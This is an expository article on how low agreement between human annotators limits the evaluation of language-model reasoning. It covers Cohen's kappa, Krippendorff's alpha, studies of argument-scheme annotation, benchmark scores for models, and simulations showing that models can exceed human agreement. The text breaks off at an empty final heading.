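# Low agreement between human annotators as a limit on evaluating model reasoning

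## What agreement between annotators measures

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who label the same material independently give it the same labels. It matters for language models because most tests of their reasoning compare their output with labels that people wrote. Suppose two careful readers have to name the pattern of the argument "The city should close the old bridge, because the engineer who inspected it says it could collapse." One labels it *argument from expert opinion*, since the support comes from an engineer's word. The other labels it *argument from consequences*, since the reason for closing the bridge is what may happen if it stays open. Both labels fit the argument. A model that answers "expert opinion" gets the point only if the makers of the test kept the first reader's label. Over a few thousand such items, the score depends on both the model's ability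 and the test makers' choices between labels.

### From readings to gold labels

The people who assign such labels are called annotators. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of annotation, interviewed ten researchers who had done annotation, and divided the process into four stages. A team first designs the task by selecting the texts, defining the labels and writing guidelines on which label fits which case. It then recruits and trains annotators and collects their labels. Next it checks quality, most often by measuring agreement on items that several people labelled. The last stage includes adjudication, in which the team settles on a final label, or a final set of labels, for each item.

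A gold label is the single final label treated as correct. (Harvey and colleagues reserve "gold" for labels that often come from experts and note that a majority label is sometimes called "silver"; other authors call both gold.) Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, list the usual ways of getting one: an expert decides the disputed items, the annotators discuss them until they agree, or the team takes the majority label. Some teams drop the disputed items instead.

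These procedures can hide disagreement. For *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024), two political scientists labelled a text separately and differed 159 times on one dimension of their scheme, a disagreement rate of 25%. They then reached consensus on every case and called the result the gold standard. A model tested against those consensus labels alone would be penalized equally for missing one of the 159 and for missing a label both experts had chosen from the start. Several researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed some of their items were truly ambiguous, but still produced one label for each because the next step of the project required it. The alternative is to keep the whole distribution of answers as a soft label.

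### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives two reasons why raw figures do not compare well across studies. First, chance agreement depends on the number of categories. Two people who label at random agree on half the items when there are two categories and on a third when there are three. Second, chance agreement depends on how evenly the labels are distributed. If two people label at random but give 95% of items one label and 5% another, they agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

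Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the annotators' agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items the first annotator put in that category times the share the second put there. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance.

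Suppose two annotators judge 100 steps of a model's reasoning as valid or flawed, and agree on 87. In one batch, both call 82 steps valid and 5 flawed, only the first calls another 6 valid, and only the second calls the remaining 7 valid. The first has then called 88 steps valid and 12 flawed, and the second 89 and 11. The agreement expected by chance is 0.88 × 0.89 + 0.12 × 0.11, or about 0.796, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796), or about 0.36. In another batch of 100, they disagree on 13 steps in the same way, but both call 44 steps valid and 43 flawed. Expected agreement is then 0.50, and kappa is 0.74.

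| Batch | Both "valid" | Both "flawed" | Split | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flawed steps | 82 | 5 | 6 + 7 | 0.87 | 0.796 | 0.36 |
| Many flawed steps | 44 | 43 | 6 + 7 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The difference comes from the rare category. In the batch with few flawed steps, at least one annotator flagged 18 steps, but both flagged only 5 of them. Artstein and Poesio show that when one category is rare, kappa comes close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. Here that share is 5 out of 11 or 5 out of 12, depending on the annotator. They think kappa should be low in such cases. Someone who marked every step valid without reading any would agree with the second annotator on 89 steps, two more than the first annotator did.

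*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of AI judges (language models that grade outputs in place of people), treats kappa's penalty as a possible distortion. When nearly every correct answer is "no", as happens in safety evaluation, kappa can be low even though the judges agree on most items, so the study also reports raw agreement. Raw agreement is useful for checking whether most labels in a file are right. But a test of whether a model can find flawed steps depends on the few "flawed" labels, and a kappa of 0.36 describes those more fairly than raw agreement of 87%.

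Other coefficients model chance agreement differently and can give different values for the same labels. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), two annotators agreed on 86.3% of items, which gave a kappa of 0.74 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.82. AC1 is less sensitive to uneven category frequencies.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the verbal scales

Cohen's kappa takes exactly two annotators and treats every disagreement as equally bad. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, explains that Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, handles missing labels and can weight disagreements by size. On a five-point scale of argument quality, for example, it can count 1 against 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 against 5. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

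Artstein and Poesio work through a case in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and checks, and differ on 12. Kappa is 0.80. Six of the 12 disagreements are between a request and a check, and if those count as half a disagreement each, alpha comes to 0.82. The weight of one half is the researcher's own choice, and another weight would give another alpha for the same labels. (James calls alpha equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators and plain categories. Artstein and Poesio's derivation puts it closer to Scott's pi, which estimates chance from the annotators' pooled labels. The numerical gap is usually tiny.)

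What counts as a good value is a matter of convention. The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch created their benchmarks to discuss one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". A University of York statistics page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, lists the benchmarks beside a version by Altman in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" and anything higher "very good". Krippendorff was stricter, treating values above 0.8 as reliable and those between 0.67 and 0.8 as allowing tentative conclusions at most. Artstein and Poesio call choosing an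 adequate level "little more than a black art". The 0.74 in the worked example is substantial by Landis and Koch's benchmarks, good by Altman's, and enough only for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's.

Small samples also make coefficients harder to interpret, and James recommends reporting a confidence interval with each one. Cohen's approximate formula for the standard error gives the 0.36 from 100 steps a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.69, which runs from "slight" to "substantial" agreement.

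### Why annotators disagree

An agreement coefficient measures how much annotators disagree, but not why. Harvey and colleagues argue that the right remedy depends on the cause. They cite a study of annotation managers who blamed most low agreement on annotators' errors and refused to pay for the work, although the instructions or the data were more likely at fault.

The simplest cause of disagreement between annotators is careless mistakes. A tired annotator might click the wrong box, or judge by key words without reading the whole text. Retraining or a second look can correct these mistakes.

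Unclear guidelines cause disagreement even among annotators who make no mistakes. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "Berlin decided". If the guidelines do not cover a city's name used for a government, one annotator will label Berlin a location and another an organization. Adding a rule resolves this disagreement, but no rule helps when the item lacks the information needed to label it. The same paper mentions a slur that the group it targets has reclaimed, where a reader would have to know who wrote the text to say whether it is hate speech.

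In the bridge argument, the problem is overlapping categories, since the argument cites an expert and also appeals to consequences. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and classified each one. Before the review, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted as agreement the cases where they accepted both labels as true at the same time, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that the annotators kept different interpretations but recognized each other's as valid.

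Some disagreements between annotators come from differences in their knowledge and values. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which deals with whether one sentence follows from another, lists annotators' background knowledge among the causes of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work that found subjectivity to be the main source of disagreement about offensive language. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) asked annotators to find arguments with unstated parts in tweets about immigration and covid, and to supply the missing parts. Agreement between the annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.516. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute some of the disagreement to the mental load of a complicated task, which makes people inconsistent, and some to real differences in how readers fill in what a writer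 left out.

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, reserve the term human label variation for plausible differences of this kind, as opposed to errors. They also note that researchers often separate the two by circular reasoning, taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then using that subjectivity to explain the disagreement. Giving annotators the same item again some weeks later partly solves this problem. An annotator who changes her answer was probably unsure or careless. If she and a colleague both stand by different answers, their readings really differ. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 papers reporting such a check among the more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics.

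What a disagreement means also depends on the purpose of the guidelines. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which discourage annotators from applying their own views, from descriptive guidelines, which encourage them to. If prescriptive guidelines require the expert label for any argument that cites an expert, the second reader of the bridge argument made a mistake, but under descriptive guidelines the same reader's label is data about how that reader interpreted the argument.

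### What a model's score is compared with

A score can compare a model with one annotator, the majority of annotators, or the truth, and the three results can differ widely. Suppose that every reasoning step in a test really is either valid or flawed, and that three annotators each judge 80% of steps correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 68% of steps: 64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong. A model that judges every step correctly will score 80% against a single annotator, about 90% against the majority, and 100% against the truth. All three scores are above the 68% limit implied by an agreement ceiling, the claim that no model can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with one another.

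Real annotators do not err independently, because they work from the same guidelines and often share training and habits. The majority label can therefore reflect a mistake they have in common. Such mistakes can also inflate a model's score. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which an annotator uses one label too often. A model that overuses the same label gets credit for matching the annotator on items where both are wrong.

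Keeping only the items on which annotators agreed reduces the problem but does not remove it. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman assume that items are either easy, so that annotators always agree on them, or hard, so that each annotator in effect flips a coin. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with two equally common categories, their kappa is 0.8. But they will have agreed on some hard items by chance, and at 95% confidence up to 125 of the 900 agreed labels (13.8%) could be accidental. Two systems that do equally well on the easy items could then differ by as many as 35 correct answers through luck. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa is likely to be about 0.64, which many researchers would reject, yet no more than about 5% of the unanimous labels would be accidental. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman admit that sorting items into two kinds is crude, but their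 calculation shows that kappa for a whole dataset is not a reliable guide to how clean the test labels are.

They add that current theory cannot determine a correct label for some hard items. A step that gives 7 × 8 as 54 is wrong whatever annotators think, but there may be no fact about which single pattern the bridge argument follows. Without a known correct label, a score on such items can only measure how closely the model matches certain people.

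Agreement among annotators shows that they apply the labels consistently, but it does not by itself show that the labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. A team can also raise agreement in ways that make the labels worse. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Annotators could not tell whether an exchange full of interruptions should count as one reference to a woman's sexual behavior or as three, so the team chose longer units of text to improve agreement. A remark that came up three times in one exchange then counted once, although the researcher believed that repetition changes the effect on a listener.

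## Argument schemes: naming the pattern of an argument

An argument scheme is a recurring pattern of everyday reasoning, written as a template with blanks for the particulars. The most widely used catalogue comes from the philosopher Douglas Walton, who published some 60 schemes with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, give this form of his argument from expert opinion:

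- Premise: Source E is an expert in subject S.
- Premise: E asserts that A, a proposition in S, is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

In the bridge argument, E is the engineer, S is the safety of bridges, and A is "the bridge could collapse". Both premises can be true and the conclusion still false, because experts make mistakes. Walton therefore paired each scheme with critical questions, which an argument of that pattern must be able to answer to be acceptable. Is the engineer an expert on this kind of bridge? Do other engineers agree with her? What did she find when she inspected it? Other schemes need other questions. For an argument from popular opinion, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) lists whether most people really hold the opinion, whether they have good evidence for it, and whether they could be biased. (Some researchers define fallacies through the same questions: *Beyond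 Logical Forms* (2026) describes a dataset that counts an argument as a fallacy if it cannot answer them.)

The scheme a critic names determines how the critic tests the argument, and some methods for checking AI systems depend on which scheme is named. *TRACE* (2026), a framework for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, scores an argument partly by the share of applicable critical questions answered. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) builds a test of models' moral reasoning on Walton's schemes. Two reviewers who name different schemes will ask different questions about the same reasoning and may score it differently.

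### From text to scheme

Argument mining is the extraction of arguments from ordinary text, by people or by software. It has three steps: finding the passages that contain an argument, splitting each argument into premises and a conclusion, and naming the scheme that connects them. If two people agree on 80% of cases at each step, independently of the other steps, they will agree on the whole analysis in only 51% of cases.

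An early choice about how to divide an argument can also change which schemes fit it. The bridge argument fits two schemes if it is treated as a single unit, but a careful reader can split it into two arguments. In the first, the engineer's word supports the claim that the bridge could collapse, which is an argument from expert opinion. In the second, the danger of collapse supports closing the bridge, which is an argument from consequences. Two people who split it this way would probably agree on both labels. If they leave it whole, they may choose different schemes even though they understand the argument in the same way.

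### Two students and thirty editorials

In *Towards Assessing Argumentation Annotation*, Lindahl, Borin and Rouces Gonzalez (2019) had two master's students of linguistics carry out every annotation step on unmarked text. The texts were 30 editorials, about 19,000 words in all, that Swedish newspapers had published before the 1973 election. The students chose from 30 of Walton's schemes, using his descriptions. They prepared by annotating three practice editorials and meeting with the project leader to discuss differences and difficulties.

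Annotator 1 found 345 arguments and Annotator 2 found 195. Much of this gap comes from how they grouped premises. They marked almost the same number of premises in the text (395 and 380), but Annotator 1 often treated each premise as a separate argument for the conclusion, while Annotator 2 usually combined all the premises for a conclusion into one argument. Annotator 1 also added 53 conclusions that the writers had left unstated, and Annotator 2 added one.

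The next table shows how many arguments matched, if two passages count as the same when they overlap by at least 90%.

| What the two annotators had in common | Matches |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | 71 |
| Conclusion and scheme | 9 |
| Conclusion and at least one premise | 20 |
| Conclusion, at least one premise, and scheme | 2 |

The students named the same scheme for 9 of the 71 shared conclusions, or 13%. The paper reports this agreement as 0.25, apparently because its formula counts each match twice. In some of the other 62 cases, the students picked different premises for the same conclusion and so chose different schemes without disagreeing about schemes. For example, both marked the conclusion that an energy crisis was not far away, and each chose a scheme that suits the premise they picked. One took rising oil and petrol prices as the premise and chose *argument from sign*. The other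 took the remark that Swedes were not used to saving and chose *argument from cause to effect*.

The 20 cases with a shared premise are a fairer test of naming, and the students named the same scheme in only two of them. The sample is small, and in most of these cases the students still differed on some other premise. But the result suggests that agreement on the earlier steps would not have been enough for them to agree on the scheme.

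The students also favoured different labels. Annotator 1 used *argument from evidence to a hypothesis* 105 times, while Annotator 2 used it 6 times. Annotator 2 most often used *argument from correlation to cause*, with 42 uses to Annotator 1's 5. In the first scheme, a hypothesis predicts an event, the event occurs, and the arguer concludes that the hypothesis is true. In the second, two things occur together, and the arguer concludes that one causes the other. Lindahl and colleagues note that one could see the first scheme as a subset of the second. Each student seems to have settled on one of the two overlapping labels and kept to it. An explicit rule for choosing between them might have removed many of these disagreements, but it would not have shown which student was right.

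### What training changed

Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2016), in *Towards Feasible Guidelines for the Annotation of Argument Schemes*, used 30 short persuasive essays in which another team had already marked the premises, the claims and the links between them, so the annotators only had to label the links. Nine graduate students with no background in linguistics or argumentation read the guidelines and, without any training, chose one of eight schemes or "no argument" for each link. Three students worked on each essay. All three chose the same label for 30 of the 302 links, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.1.

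Musi and her co-authors then revised the guidelines, trained two non-experts for two hours, and gave them and an expert the 10 essays with the lowest agreement. Kappa rose to 0.31 from −0.01 on the same essays in the first round, a larger improvement than a comparison with the overall 0.1 would show. Not all of it can be credited to training. The guidelines had changed and an expert had joined, although the two non-experts reached the same level between themselves (0.307). Essays selected for low agreement would also probably show higher agreement the second time even if nothing else changed.

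A later project found a similar level of agreement, with a kappa of 0.296. In *A Multi-layer Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Text*, Musi, Alhindi and colleagues gave six annotators an hour of training and had three of them label each of 40 very short texts. The annotators were students of linguistics and argumentation or doctoral students in language technology.

Many of the remaining disagreements in the essays came from the earlier team's markings. When the trained annotators' labels are compared in pairs, one person chose "no argument" and the other chose a scheme in 91 of the 141 disagreements. Some marked links were not arguments. In one essay, the statement that nobody should restrict artists' work was marked as support for the claim that artists must have freedom, but it only repeats the claim. An annotator who trusted the marking had to find a scheme for it anyway. In the later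 project, one annotator chose "none" 21 times, while the two other annotators of the same texts always picked a scheme.

### Sixty schemes and a decision tree

In *Annotating Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues (2020) reported much higher agreement with many more labels. They used the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, in which earlier annotators had marked 505 inferences from a premise to a conclusion. Two annotators trained in argument analysis and already familiar with schemes chose among Walton's 60 main schemes, using a decision tree of yes/no questions. Cohen's kappa was 0.723.

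That figure comes from the 10.2% of inferences that both people labelled, or about 52. A rough interval shows how much this matters. If the 52 had the same mix of schemes as the whole debate, chance agreement was about 0.07, and a kappa of 0.723 means that the two agreed on about 74% of the inferences, or 38 or 39 of them. The standard error is then

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 52) / (1 − 0.07) ≈ 0.065

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.85. Even the lower end is well above 0.31, so luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the difference from the essays. By Landis and Koch's benchmarks, though, the true value could lie anywhere from the edge of "moderate" to "almost perfect".

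The 52 inferences are also too few to test 60 schemes. The annotators used only 38 of the schemes in the whole debate, and ten of those only once. *Argument from example* appears 81 times and *argument from expert opinion* 3 times. The kappa therefore mainly reflects how well the two people agreed on the common schemes, and gives almost no information about whether they could reliably recognize an argument from expert opinion.

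The same two annotators also labelled the debate with a different typology, the Periodic Table of Arguments, which Jean Wagemans designed. Walton collected his schemes from arguments that people actually make. Wagemans instead derived 36 types from three separate decisions:

| Decision | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Is each statement one of fact, value or policy? | 0.778 |
| Do premise and conclusion share a subject or a predicate? | 0.851 |
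| Is the argument first-order or second-order? | 0.658 |
| Resulting type | 0.689 |

In "The suspect was speeding, because he left skid marks," the conclusion and the premise have the same subject. The argument is also first-order, since the premise is a simple statement about the suspect. In a second-order argument, the premise is about the conclusion as a whole, as in "We use only 10% of our brains, because Einstein said so."

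The kappa of 0.658 is low despite raw agreement of 98.0% on the same decision because only 11 of the 505 arguments were second-order. When a category is this rare, even one disagreement can lower kappa sharply. A sample of 50 would give exactly these figures if both annotators called one argument second-order and disagreed about only one other.

### Can both labels be right?

One inference the annotators disagreed on came from Clinton. She said she would pay for her proposals by raising taxes on the wealthy, and that it was time for the wealthy and corporations to pay "their fair share". One annotator labelled this *practical reasoning* and the other *argument from values*.

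In practical reasoning, a person should take an action because it would help achieve their goal. Clinton's goal is that the wealthy pay their fair share, and the action is to raise their taxes. In an argument from values, judging a value to be good gives a person a reason to commit to a goal. Here the value is fairness, and the goal is a tax system in which the wealthy pay more. Both readings account for everything she said.

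The two schemes lead to different critical questions, and a good critic would want to ask both sets. For practical reasoning, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* includes the question of which other goals might conflict with the stated one, so Clinton might have to say what the tax would do to investment. For an argument from values, the questions include whether the value is positive, so she might have to defend her idea of fairness.

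Both labels are defensible. Clinton's conclusion is a plan of action, which favours *practical reasoning*, but the only support she gives for it is a moral judgment, which favours *argument from values*. Visser and colleagues point out that Walton's catalogue contains a subtype called *value-based practical reasoning*. It fits the whole argument, but their guidelines left it out because they covered only the 60 main schemes. The annotators therefore had to choose between two labels that each fit part of the argument, and neither annotator misread it. *Argument from expert opinion* would still have been a mistake, because Clinton cites no expert.

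One remedy is to allow several labels. *R-Debater* (2025), a system that generates debate speeches, uses a language model to list every scheme in an utterance, with a short reason for each. Such a list would keep both readings of Clinton's argument, but it would not show whether the two schemes are alternative readings of one inference or name two separate inferences, as in the bridge argument.

### What raises agreement, and what it costs

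Marking the arguments in advance removes disagreements about where they are and what belongs to them, but the schemes can still be hard to name, as the kappa of 0.1 on the marked essays shows. Visser's agreement figure of 0.723 applies only to people who are given a premise and a conclusion, and someone who has to find the arguments in a raw transcript may do much worse. The markings can also be wrong. In the debate, 12 inferences fitted neither Walton's nor Wagemans' typology, in some cases because the earlier annotators had marked an inference where there was probably none.

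In training, annotators learn the guidelines' conventions for borderline cases. Their agreement afterwards shows that they can apply those conventions, which is useful, but people who have not learned them may read the same arguments differently. Some confusions also survive training. The untrained annotators of the essays often mixed up *causal* arguments with *practical evaluation*, in which the judgment that something is good or bad supports a recommendation. One example was the argument that the law should prohibit certain advertisements because they harm children. The later project clarified the definitions, but this was still its most frequent confusion, with 42 pairs of conflicting labels. When annotators keep confusing two categories after the guidelines have directly addressed the distinction, the categories themselves probably overlap.

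A decision tree gives annotators the same questions for choosing from a long list of schemes, but the order of the questions can determine their choice before they have considered the alternatives. After the study, Visser and colleagues developed their tree into a longer key that first separates arguments that rely on a source from all others. A reader who applies it to the whole bridge argument will probably notice the engineer, take the branch for sources, and never reach *argument from consequences*. Two readers who do this will agree only because the question about sources comes first.

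Wagemans' three decisions are easier to make one at a time, but if annotators cannot make one of them, the argument receives no type. This happened to 85 of the 505 inferences (17%), compared with 14 (3%) under Walton's scheme list. Most often, annotators could not decide between a shared subject and a shared predicate, which happened in 73 cases. A later revision of the guidelines addressed this problem.

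Merging similar schemes increases the number of matches between annotators more than it improves agreement beyond chance. When Lindahl and colleagues sorted the schemes into broader groups, the matches among the 71 shared conclusions rose from 9 to 17. But having fewer categories also makes chance agreement more likely, and these counts do not correct for it. Musi and colleagues merged the eight schemes used for the essays into three classes. The number of links on which all three annotators agreed rose from 30 to 77, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, hardly changed.

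Merging can also destroy the link between a label and its critical questions. Visser and colleagues describe a study of schoolchildren's talk about science projects in which Richard Duschl started with nine of Walton's schemes and ended with four general labels. These labels no longer corresponded to particular schemes, so a reader who knows an argument's label does not know which questions to ask about it. The only apparent reason for the change was to improve agreement.

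### Language models on the same task

Most tests of models on schemes cover only the final step, in which the model receives an argument and picks a label from a short list. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of argumentation skills with 46 tasks, includes one where the model assigns each argument from online debates to one of six schemes or to "other". The task is scored by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for all labels. A label's F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with what share of the label's cases it finds. Random guessing among seven equally common labels would score about 0.14.

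| Model | Instructions only | With four examples | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-22b | 0.242 | 0.231 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-32b | about 0.28 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | about 0.33 | 0.257 | 0.203 |

(The two approximate values follow from the averages that Ajjour and colleagues report for the group of tasks.) These are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Some of the scores are also weak evidence about how well the tested models identify argument schemes. When Qwen3-32b reasoned step by step, it reached its output limit before answering in 78% of cases across the benchmark's reasoning tasks, and Ajjour and colleagues assigned a random label in those cases. Most of the answers behind its 0.134 were therefore probably random, which would explain why that score is close to what guessing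 would give.

The reference labels are a bigger problem. They come from *ArgU* (Saha and Srihari, 2023), a collection of 69,428 arguments. According to Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, Saha and Srihari assigned the scheme labels using RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model. A score on this task therefore measures how closely a newer model reproduces RoBERTa's labels. When the two differ, the newer model may well be right, and we can't estimate how often from agreement between human annotators elsewhere.

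Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tested seven models against scheme labels that people had assigned. Their main dataset, EthiX, contains 686 arguments from the debate website Kialo, and its annotators reached moderate agreement. The larger models identified the schemes satisfactorily, while the smaller ones did poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was most consistently the best. Adding the steps of Visser's key to the instructions did not meaningfully improve performance, so the lack of a procedure did not explain the poor results.

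The researchers also used arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written to fit a given scheme, so the label is known in advance if the model followed its instructions. Unlike ordinary arguments, these spell out the scheme's template, which makes the labels more dependable but also makes the scheme easier to recognize. One includes separate labelled premises that a named doctor is an expert in neuroscience and that she asserts the dangers of legal cannabis. A typical EthiX argument for the same scheme includes only the claim that, according to the WHO, masks reduce the spread of Covid.

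Lindahl (2025), in *LLMs as annotators of argumentation*, reused the 30 Swedish editorials and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet do the full task, from finding the arguments to naming the schemes. GPT-4o found 187 arguments and Claude 372, a gap much like the one between the two students. Krippendorff's alpha for which words belonged to an argument was 0.15 between the students and 0.26 between the models. In the few arguments where all four annotators had the same conclusion and shared a premise, the models often agreed on the scheme, while the students more often disagreed.

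Neither the models' agreement with each other nor their disagreement with the students shows whether the models were right. The models may agree because they learned similar habits from similar training text. GPT-4o's second most frequent label was *argument from example*, which neither student used, so a test with the students' labels as its gold standard would have counted all of those uses as errors. But Visser's more experienced annotators, working on a different kind of text, used that scheme more than any other.

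In EthiX, the question "Should Covid-19 vaccines be mandatory?" is paired with the argument that some places in the US require healthcare workers to have flu vaccinations. The gold label is *argument from example*, which generalizes from one case. A model that answered *argument from analogy* would be marked wrong, even though the template for analogy fits well. On that reading, flu vaccination is similar to Covid vaccination, a requirement is acceptable for flu, and so it is acceptable for Covid. *Argument from expert opinion* would not fit, because the argument cites no expert.

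A test can use this difference by requiring the model to name the scheme and fill in its template. A person can then check whether the premises and conclusion are in the text. This separates a defensible second reading from a misreading better than the label alone does, and it works equally well for human annotators. However, it is slower, and a fluent model can force almost any argument into almost any template, so the checkers will sometimes disagree about whether the filled-in version matches what the writer meant.

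## Simulated annotators: can a model beat human agreement?

A model's accuracy can exceed the level of agreement between human annotators, but the belief that agreement sets a ceiling is common in research on language. Trained annotators of the persuasive essays reached a kappa of only 0.31 when they named argument schemes, and on this view no model could do better, since a model can hardly match people more often than they match each other. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers that state this belief. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim wrote that average agreement figures "should be seen as upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". Resnik and Lin made a different claim, that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance". This is closer to the truth, because unreliable labels make it harder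 to tell two good models apart.

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, still treats the agreement between two trained annotators as the "practical ceiling" for the task. For one of these biases, the bandwagon effect, their kappa is 0.23. Comparing models with careful people makes sense, but a model could score higher than they do.

### The arithmetic

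A model can exceed human agreement in the earlier example, where each annotator gets 80% of yes/no items right and makes mistakes independently. Any two annotators agree on 68% of items, while a perfect model agrees with each annotator on 80%. The perfect model agrees with the majority vote of three annotators on 89.6% of items, because the majority is right when all three are right (51.2%) or exactly two are (38.4%).

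A model does not have to be perfect to pass the supposed ceiling. If each annotator has accuracy a and the model has accuracy m, then

(model's agreement with an annotator) − (annotators' agreement with each other) = (m − a)(2a − 1)

For annotators who do better than guessing, the difference is positive whenever the model is more accurate than they are.

| Reference labels | Another annotator (80% accurate) | Model with 85% accuracy | Perfect model |
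|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 68% | 71% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 73.8% | 77.7% | 89.6% |
| Majority of five | 76.5% | 80.9% | 94.2% |

With more annotators, every score in the table moves closer to the real accuracy, which is 80% for the other annotator and 85% and 100% for the two models. Random mistakes in the reference labels lower the other annotator's score as well as the models' scores.

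### Real systems and simulated annotators

Boguslav and Cohen searched the literature for the origin of the claim that human agreement is a ceiling on system performance, and also hired a professional search service. None of the papers that asserted the ceiling cited evidence for it. The service found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored above human agreement. For these systems, the median agreement between annotators was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. The tasks included finding particular kinds of terms in clinical notes and detecting deception in trials, which people do only slightly better than chance.

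One sound counterexample refutes a claim about every system. But the 20 systems do not show how often models exceed human agreement, because the service searched for such cases and set the others aside. Some of the comparisons may also be uneven, because researchers usually compare a system's F1 score with the annotators' kappa, and the two measures coincide only when chance agreement is close to zero. On a task with two labels, a system can have an F1 above the annotators' kappa without matching people any better than they match each other.

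*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoids both problems by simulating annotators and using the same measures for people and model. Each item in the paper's first simulation is a number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. An annotator answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^−x), so an item with x = 0 gets a "yes" half the time and an item with x = 1 gets one 73% of the time. Two such annotators both label 100 test items and split another 1,000 training items evenly between them. A simple statistical model (a logistic regression) learns from the training labels. Over 100 runs, the average kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator.

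The model agrees with each annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other because it is consistent. At x = 1, both annotators say "yes" 53% of the time and both say "no" 7% of the time, so they agree on about 61% of such items. The trained model always gives the likelier answer, "yes", and matches each annotator 73% of the time.

A kappa of 0.16 is lower than most projects would accept, so Richie and colleagues ran a second experiment with 54 combinations of conditions. They made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for saying "yes", and based their labels partly on a second feature hidden from the model. In half of the combinations, they made the model sample its answers from its estimated probabilities. The model's average F1 was higher than the annotators' in 46 of the 54 combinations. Different thresholds increased its lead, because it learned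 a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

The model fell short in eight combinations, all of which included the hidden feature. In seven, it was also answering at random. In the eighth it was not, but the annotators were at their most consistent, shared one threshold and relied heavily on the hidden feature, so they agreed on items that the model lacked the information to decide.

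Richie and colleagues chose the strength of the hidden feature to produce both outcomes, so the 46 wins don't predict results on real tasks. Their model also had the same mathematical form as the annotators. On a real reasoning task, a model's performance depends heavily on whether it has the information that people use. Two readers who know Swedish politics in 1973 might agree on what an editorial from that year left unsaid, while a model without that knowledge would do worse than either.

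The idea that human agreement limits model scores may appeal to people partly because the two tend to rise together. Their correlation was 0.48 in the first simulation and 0.51 across all the real systems that Boguslav and Cohen examined. Low agreement is therefore a reason to expect a low score, but people who treat agreement as a limit may stop using a test too early. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen built a new test of word similarity, SimLex-999, after models had reached the agreement level on older tests. Richie and colleagues point out that the older tests could still have guided improvements.

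### Limits that do hold

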